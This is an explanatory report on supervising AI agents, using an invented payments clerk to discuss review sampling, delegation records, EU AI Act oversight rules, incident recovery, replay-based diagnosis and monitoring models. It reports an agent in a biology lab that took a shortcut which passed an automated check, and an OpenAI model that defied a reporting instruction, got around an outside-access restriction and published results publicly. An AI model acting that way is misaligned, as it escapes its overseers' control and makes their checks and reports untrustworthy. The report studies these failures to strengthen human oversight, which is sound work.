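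| Smaller deliveries | All 20 arrive in parts, with about as much to read | 10, unless they pile up |
| Review by risk | Marta reviews the 8 with the most at stake | 12 |
| Random sampling | Marta reviews 8 that a program picks | 12 |
| Automated first review | A model reads all 20 and Marta reads its findings | None if this halves her review time, otherwise up to 10 |

The firm could limit work in progress by stopping agents from starting a job while five are waiting for Marta or under review. She reviews ten jobs a day, so five take her half a day and no finished job waits long. If she finds a bad rule, she also has only a few finished jobs to correct. However, the limit moves the wait to requests that no agent has started, and a manager who sees idle agents will ask Marta to hurry. The limit makes sense for payments because an idle agent costs little, but it would be wasteful for converting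 files, where a program can check the result.

Smaller deliveries shorten the review queue, because short reviews are easier to fit into a day and vary less in length. Faults are also easier to locate in a small change. In Anthropic's announcement, the automated reviewer found an average of 7.5 issues in changes of over 1,000 lines and 0.5 in changes of under 50 lines. That is fewer than 7.5 issues per 1,000 lines in the large changes and more than 10 per 1,000 in the small ones. The reviewer may find a larger share of the faults when it has less to read, but small changes could also contain more faults per line.

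However, splitting work into smaller deliveries adds review time, because the reviewer has to recall the context for each one. If Marta needs 10 minutes to remind herself about a supplier and 50 minutes to check the work, reviewing it in one delivery takes an hour, but reviewing it in five parts takes an hour and 40 minutes. Splitting can also hide faults that show only in the whole, such as September's missing invoice. Deliveries also don't automatically stay small. At the company with the doubling target, the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines.

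*Review by risk.* Wei You Pan, an executive at the database company MongoDB, argues in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times) that banks should decide what people review based on the effect on customers, the money at stake, how easily the bank can reverse the action and how uncertain the case is. He notes that Singapore's financial regulator also asks for controls in proportion to risk. The article is an opinion piece without empirical testing, but its criteria largely agree with the three tests for delegation.

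The weakness is that somebody has to judge a change's risk before anyone has looked at it closely. Anthropic describes a one-line change that seemed routine but would have stopped users from logging in. Without firm rules, reviewers may even focus on the wrong changes. In the open-source projects examined in *On Autopilot?* (2026), AI-assisted changes from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members.

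If 2 per cent of a large number of jobs are faulty, a reviewer who never misses a fault has a chance of 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent, of finding at least one in a random sample of 50. If she spots only half of the faults, each job has a 1 per cent chance of revealing one, and her chance of finding at least one in the sample is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. To be 95 per cent sure of finding at least one fault, a perfect reviewer would need to check 149 jobs, and one who spots half would need to check 299.

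Finding no faults in 50 jobs is therefore weak reassurance. The true fault rate could still be nearly 6 per cent if the reviewer catches every fault, and nearly 12 per cent if the reviewer catches half. Even half may be optimistic, given how people's attention declined over a series of approval prompts. The firm could plant errors in the jobs Marta reviews to measure what share she catches.

The main objection to sampling is that it measures faults but hardly prevents them. If Marta reviews 50 jobs out of 1,000, about 95 per cent of the faulty ones go through unreviewed. That is acceptable for misfiled receipts, but one wrong payment of €400,000 would matter more than the average. Sampling complements review by risk by checking jobs the firm has classed as safe.

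A model can do a first review of every job without fatigue. If it clears away simple faults, Marta can spend her time on the rest. But someone also has to read its comments. At the company that He and colleagues studied, review software wrote about half of all comments.

More seriously, the reviewer may share the errors of the agent it reviews, as a second agent given the same prompt might. Suppose 100 jobs are faulty, half because the agent misunderstood the goal and half because of slips. A reviewer with the same misunderstanding catches none of the first 50 and, say, 40 of the slips. That looks like good work, but 50 of the 60 remaining faults are misunderstandings. Marta receives tidier files, marked as having passed review, whose faults are harder to see. A model from another company may help, but it also needs Marta's statement of the goal and the delivery records.

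These remedies work better in combination. Suppose four of the 20 daily jobs move money or change bank details. After a model has read all 20, Marta reviews those four, plus four that a program picks at random from the other 16. With eight reviews a day, her turnaround returns to about half a day. She samples 80 ordinary jobs in a month. If 2 per cent of ordinary jobs are faulty and she spots half the faults in the jobs she reviews, she has a 55 per cent chance of catching at least one fault in that month. Reaching a 95 per cent chance takes about 15 weeks.

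Twelve jobs a day still go out without anyone looking at them. He and colleagues advise firms to decide in advance which work may go out unreviewed, and to set targets for how much people review and how closely, alongside any target for output. Marta's director should therefore see the number of unreviewed jobs and silent approvals next to the hours saved. If the eight reviews become twelve, the agents should wait until Marta has caught up.

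## Assigning responsibility, stopping and recovering

Twelve jobs a day now leave Marta's firm without anyone looking at them, and eventually one will be wrong. Somebody will have to stop the agent, repair the damage and explain what happened. If nobody has agreed beforehand who that is, it will probably be Marta, because her name is on the payment file.

### The delegation record

Firms that have to document who oversees an AI system tend to point to an organisational chart, according to an article from IAPP, an association for privacy and AI governance professionals. Marta's chart shows that she reports to the director, but not whether she may refuse a payment file on the last working day of the month.

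A written record should answer six questions. The answers below are invented, like the rest of Marta's job.

| Question | Answer for the monthly supplier payments |
|---|---|
| Who may delegate what? | Marta may give the agent the collecting, the matching and the drafting of the payment file. She keeps tolerances, disputes and the release of money. Only the director can add tasks. |
| What are the limits of the agent's authority? | It can read invoices, orders and delivery records, and write to one working folder. It can't reach the bank, the supplier register or outside email. It can't start other agents, and it adds to its notes only with Marta's consent. |
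| What evidence does it need before it acts? | Before matching, the number of invoices agrees with the ledger. Before drafting the file, every match has an order number and a delivery number. Before Marta pays, the payments, exceptions and confirmed duplicates add up to the number collected. |
| Who can stop it? | Marta, her deputy Jonas or the IT administrator on duty, without asking anyone first. The administrator can also cancel the agent's passwords. |
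| Who answers for the result? | Marta, for a file she accepts. The director, for the number of jobs she has to review, for work that goes out unreviewed and for any file released against her objection. The IT department, for the agent's permissions and logs. |
| When does the firm review the arrangement? | Every three months, and at once after a wrong payment, a change of model or a change in permissions. |

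Marta now uploads the payment file to the bank herself, so the agent needs no bank access and the most dangerous approval prompt disappears.

The fifth answer is to divide responsibility by who controls what. Marta can judge a file, but she doesn't decide how many files arrive or which logs the software keeps. If the director doubles the number of jobs and a bad file gets through, the director shares the responsibility for it.

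The agent also needs clear instructions for each job. Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, find that Anthropic's advice on directing teams of agents reads like a manual for human managers: give a clear objective, specify the output, explain which tools to use and set boundaries. They advise firms to pass unusual cases to a person, especially when a decision has legal or financial consequences, and to have the agent prepare a short brief. When a supplier's bank details change, Marta's brief should show the old details, the new ones and where the request came from. The article offers management advice and doesn't test it.

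### Responsibility without the means to supervise

A record can also make things worse if it names Marta as responsible without giving her the means to supervise. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, July 2026), published by the research institute Data & Society, argues that companies treat the user as the safety mechanism without giving that person the authority or resources for it. Passi and Singh call this user a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, because the user absorbs the blame for failures that other people shaped, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash.

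The argument is based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, interviews and earlier research. The laboratory's scientists turn pieces of ordinary research into repeatable tasks, run agents such as Claude Code and Codex on them, and examine the results and traces.

In one task, an agent had to compare how fast a group of fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speed, then average across the group. The agent used a single fly to represent the group. By chance, that fly moved at close to the group's average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

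Passi and Singh conclude that effective oversight has four components. *Knowledge* means understanding what the agent can do and how it tends to fail. *Observation* means seeing and interpreting its steps and assumptions, as well as the result. *Control* means being able to direct it, for example by restricting its tools and data. *Timely intervention* means pausing, correcting or reversing its work before errors build up. It depends on the other three, because a supervisor who has a stop button still needs to know when to press it.

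In the systems they observed, builders put more effort into intervention than into knowledge and observation. Adding a confirmation prompt is easier than giving a usable account of what the agent did. In one study they cite, five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words, to work out which two birthplaces of American presidents are farthest apart. A person reading 250 words a minute would need almost half an hour to get through those messages.

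Controlling the agent also takes work. The scientists disagreed about how much of the method to put in its instructions. The agent had to guess more when the instructions were sparse, but by the time the scientists had written full ones, they had already done much of the thinking. In one small test, the agent cost more to run with the fuller instructions, though it did slightly better.

The fieldwork shows in detail how hard supervision is, even for experts who have set time aside to study an agent's traces. It gives less support to the claim about blame, because nobody in the laboratory cases takes the blame for an agent's mistake. That claim rests on how firms assign responsibility. Passi also took part in the interview study of developers' oversight described earlier, so the two works aren't fully independent.

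They recommend sharing responsibility between the companies that build agents and those that deploy them. A deploying firm should specify who can halt an agent, cancel its access, require a rerun or contest a result before anyone relies on it. It should give those people time and training, and secure the right to see the supplier's logs after a failure. The fieldwork didn't compare firms that follow these recommendations with firms that don't.

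### What limits and automated checks can replace

Others conclude instead that, because human supervision is weak, technical limits and automated checks should replace most human approval. Anthropic acted on a version of this view when it made an automated check the default in Claude Code. Willison goes further, preferring to keep agents away from harmful tools altogether.

The evidence on each side covers different failures. Anthropic's check did better than people at catching plainly dangerous commands. In the fly experiment, every action was permitted but the method was wrong, and an automatic check of the final numbers had already passed the work.

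A different program could have caught the shortcut by counting how many flies contributed to the average, but somebody who knew the method would have had to think of counting them. An automated check can spare Marta from looking at the same thing 400 times, but she still has to decide what is worth checking.

Technical limits are simpler to justify. An agent with no access to the bank can't pay the wrong supplier, however badly it reasons. But a limit can have gaps, and it doesn't prevent mistakes in work the agent is permitted to do, such as a wrong match.

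Partnership on AI, a nonprofit with members from industry and research, proposes "real-time failure detection", in which automated monitoring follows the agent's actions and either halts the run or passes the case to a person. Under this proposal, three criteria determine how much monitoring an agent needs.

| Criterion | Calls for more monitoring | Calls for less | Marta's agent |
|---|---|---|---|
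| Stakes | Sensitive financial data, legal liability, people's health or safety | Scheduling, summaries, text for a website | High, because it prepares payments |
| Reversibility | Transferring money, deleting data, sending messages | Working in a test environment | Good until Marta uploads the file |
| Affordances (what the agent's design lets it do) | Choosing and combining its own tools, memory that lasts between jobs | Fixed tools and a fixed workflow | Mixed: restricted access, but it keeps notes |

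Because no single check catches everything, Partnership on AI recommends checks before an action, during it and across several steps. It also warns that monitoring can cost about as much as running the agents, and that a badly adjusted monitor may overwhelm people or miss critical failures. The criteria are a framework and aren't based on measured failure rates. Still, they show that Marta could reduce what the agent can access, which is cheaper than adding more monitoring.

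### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act combines human supervision with technical limits. According to an explanatory passage reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 73*, a system should respond to its human operator and, where appropriate, have built-in constraints that it can't override.

The binding rule on human oversight is Article 14, and it applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Their providers, the companies that develop them or sell them under their own name, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page lists what the people in charge must be able to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

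- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults;
- remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse what it produces;
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

The oversight measures must fit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. The provider can build them into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to implement. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can exempt police, migration, border and asylum authorities from this rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

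Deployers must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page.

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk systems start on different dates for two groups. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* describes the first group, under Annex III, as stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services. The second group is AI built into products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives 2 December 2027 for the first group and 2 August 2028 for the second. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) shows that these dates replace 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. The amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July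 2026, so many older guides to the Act give outdated dates.

Marta's agent is probably outside Article 14, because reconciling suppliers' invoices isn't in any of those fields. But the classification depends on how a firm uses a system. IAPP contrasts a chatbot that answers general questions from employees with systems that rank job applicants or assess creditworthiness. If the firm later let the agent assess the credit of individual customers, it would have to reconsider the classification. It should write down its reasons whatever it concludes.

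Neither article sets a minimum time per decision or a share of errors that overseers must catch. A firm could have a stop button, a training certificate and a reviewer who approves everything. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) considers how authorities might check compliance, from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether the oversight works. Marta approves each payment in a second and a half, which might pass a checklist but would fail an experiment with planted errors.

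### Five steps after a failure

Suppose in early November a supplier phones to say the firm has paid it too much. The supplier had issued a credit note for €4,500, which reduces what the firm owes, but the agent treated it as an invoice. The firm paid €4,500 when it should have deducted €4,500, so it overpaid by €9,000. The credit note carried real order and delivery numbers, so it matched the firm's records, and every total agreed.

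This procedure is a rule of thumb, and nobody seems to have tested it as a whole.

1. Stop. Jonas halts the November run and the administrator cancels the agent's access. Closing the window isn't enough if the agent has scheduled another job or started a helper. They also hold back any payment file that the agent prepared under the same rules.
2. Preserve the record. They copy the trace, the plan, the invoices, the agent's notes, its permissions and the version of the model. They do this before asking the agent to explain or repair anything, because it may write over files as it works, and its explanation is weak evidence anyway.
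3. Find the first wrong step. Marta starts at the bad payment and works backwards, comparing each step with records the agent didn't write. The payment follows from the match, and the match from the collecting step, where the agent filed a document headed "credit note" among the invoices.
4. Undo. She lists everything that used the mistake: the payment, the supplier's balance, the October report and perhaps other credit notes. She corrects what she can, asks for the money back and tells whoever relied on the report. She also checks the agent's notes.
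5. Restart with narrower authority. The agent repeats October on copies, with a new rule for credit notes. Then it handles 20 live invoices, and Marta checks them all. The firm gives back the remaining tasks one at a time.

The third step may lead to a person's mistake. Marta approved a plan that didn't mention credit notes, so the first mistake was partly hers. If the firm uses the record only to decide whom to punish, she has a reason to stop looking once she reaches the agent's error.

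### Testing a diagnosis by replaying the run

A plausible diagnosis can be wrong, so in *ReplayRCA*, Canale and Soulis (2026) test diagnoses by rerunning the job from the disputed step. They built a simulated back office for an online shop, where agents refund late deliveries, handle product recalls and correct stock records. A program compares the final state with the correct one, and the researchers can restore the simulation to its exact state before any step.

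They collected 62 runs that had failed in a stable way and averaged 66 steps. Another model reads the whole log, picks one step and proposes one replacement action. The researchers restore the simulation, carry out the new action and let the original agent continue alone, five times. They also do this five times with the agent's original action, as a placebo. The score is the difference:

repair = (successes with the new action ÷ 5) − (successes with the original action ÷ 5)

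In one failed run, the agent's email to a customer about late-delivery compensation was missing or incomplete. Nine of the 13 models replaced the email. With seven of the replacements, the agent succeeded five times out of five, compared with one in five under the placebo, so those models each scored 80 points. Another model changed the amount of a refund one step earlier. The agent then failed all five times, although it had succeeded three times out of five with the original refund, so that correction scored minus 60.

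The best model, Grok 4.7, averaged 51.3 points, but the differences between the 13 models may be due to chance. Five of the 62 failures were not repaired by any model. When the researchers restarted runs at a random step and changed nothing, the agent succeeded about 28 per cent of the time. So if Marta adds a rule, reruns October and gets the right result, she hasn't shown that the rule made the difference. She should also rerun October a few times without the rule.

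Any correction that works counts toward the score, even if it comes long after the first mistake. Canale and Soulis describe an agent that skips the refund policy at step 5 and pays a wrong refund at step 40. Either making it read the policy or correcting the refund could make the run succeed. The difference matters for the procedure above because if Marta corrects only the payment, October will be right, but the agent will file November's credit notes as invoices too.

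### The cost of needless intervention

Canale and Soulis also had models supervise runs live. Before every irreversible action, the supervisor could let the action proceed or replace it, but could replace only one action per run. Of the 87 runs, 62 were heading for failure and 25 for success, but the supervisor wasn't told which were which. The researchers deducted five points for each intervention to represent the downside of interrupting.

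| Supervisor | Gain on failing runs, before the deduction | False alarms in 25 good runs | Net score over all 87 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45.5 | 2 | 29.1 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.5 | 3 | 27.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 35.5 | 1 | 21.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 32.9 | 8 | 19.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 30.6 | 3 | 18.1 |

False alarms did almost no harm to the good runs, because the agent usually finished the task anyway. The five-point penalty is an assumption, but the supervisors' ranking stayed the same when the researchers tried penalties from zero to 20.

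Most of these runs were failing, which would be unusual in an office. Suppose instead that only 50 of 1,000 jobs are heading for failure and the supervisors behave as they did in the experiment. Gemini would intervene about 124 times and rescue about 23 jobs. If each intervention loses the equivalent of a twentieth of a job, Gemini's would lose about six jobs in total. Luna would intervene about 354 times and rescue about 16 jobs but lose the equivalent of nearly 18, so the firm would be slightly better off without it. These figures are rough because the false-alarm rates come from only 25 runs, but they show why a supervisor that looks useful when most runs are failing may interrupt too often in ordinary work.

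GPT-6.1 Sol scored 30.6 points as a live supervisor and 45.2 when it diagnosed the same failed runs afterwards. As a supervisor, it tended to step in early and make the agent read something, but the agent could still repeat its mistake. The other three models tested in both roles showed no clear gap. A firm should therefore test a supervising model on live runs rather than choose it for how well it explains failures afterwards.

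The agents in the study were small models making unintentional mistakes, and one of them produced 41 of the 62 failures. No people supervised them, so the results can't be compared with Marta's performance. She also can't restore the bank to its state before a payment, so the replay should run on copies.

### How OpenAI paused and restored an agent

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a recovery at the company, which had given staff limited access to a model designed to work alone for very long periods. In one case, OpenAI told the model to report results only on the company's Slack. The model instead followed the public instructions for the contest it was working on, got around a restriction on outside access and published its result on GitHub.

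OpenAI's pre-release tests had not revealed this kind of behaviour. After several such incidents, OpenAI paused access and used the failures to write new tests. It also trained the model to retain instructions better during long runs.

It then added a monitor that follows the whole run, because a series of steps can be unacceptable even if each one looks harmless. The monitor can pause the run and alert the user, who examines the work and lets the run continue if the alarm was false. Users can also see more of what the agent has done.

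Before restoring access, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. It then restored limited access and, by 20 July, had seen no serious circumvention in several weeks. OpenAI made the first version of the safeguards deliberately cautious and has since adjusted it to interrupt people less.

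The sequence is close to the procedure above, and it also shows that some actions can't be fully undone. OpenAI quickly withdrew the published result, but other contestants had already seen it and used the idea in their own entries.

OpenAI reports on itself here and gives no counts or catch rates. The replays didn't always lead the model to repeat its earlier behaviour, so the absence of that behaviour in a replay doesn't prove that a safeguard worked. One of the missed "low-severity" actions was a command that would have ended every process the agent was allowed to end on that machine, but it timed out before it ran. If OpenAI rated severity by the damage done, this action looked harmless only by luck. Marta's firm could avoid that problem by recording the worst that an action could have done as well as what it did.

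### Keeping reviewers competent

All of this depends on people who can still recognise a mistake. Common suggestions are to plant errors in the work they review, give them regular periods of hands-on work, and protect their authority to object. There is little direct evidence on any of these measures for people who supervise AI agents.

Planting errors has been useful for measurement, as in Anthropic's experiment, but that experiment can't show whether reviewers improve when they learn what they missed. If people are more likely to catch a bad request when bad requests are common, planted errors could keep Marta alert. But she would then also do better in a week full of planted errors than in a normal one.

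Measuring one reviewer this way is slow. If Marta catches six of ten planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 26 to 88 per cent. If she catches 20 of 40, the range narrows to between 34 and 66 per cent, but planting 40 errors at two a week takes 20 weeks. Jonas should plant the errors and keep the list, and a program should confirm that none remain before any money moves.

Measuring people individually is worthwhile. Schneier and Sanders mention Harvard Medical School research in which AI tools improved some doctors' diagnoses and worsened others'.

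The recommendation to do some work by hand follows from Bainbridge's warning about lost practice, but none of the studies of AI agents described here tests it. Matching 20 invoices by hand each month would take Marta 100 minutes, compared with 80 for checking the agent's matches for the same invoices. Doing so would give her practice and an independent check on the agent. She should include invoices that the agent found easy, because she no longer sees those otherwise.

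The law requires reviewers of high-risk systems to have the authority to object, and elsewhere this is a recommendation. The legal requirement doesn't show that the measure works, and no experiment in this report compares reviewers who can safely refuse with reviewers who can't. The argument for it is based on incentives. If Marta refuses a faulty file on the last day of the month, suppliers wait for their money and the figure for hours saved looks worse, but if she approves it, the fault may never be noticed.

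The firm can at least make it easier for Marta to refuse by leaving refusals out of her performance review and counting how often the director overrules her. The AI Act also allows national laws and collective agreements to protect workers more strongly when employers use AI, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The director can still release a file that Marta has refused, but must do so in writing and is then responsible for the payments.
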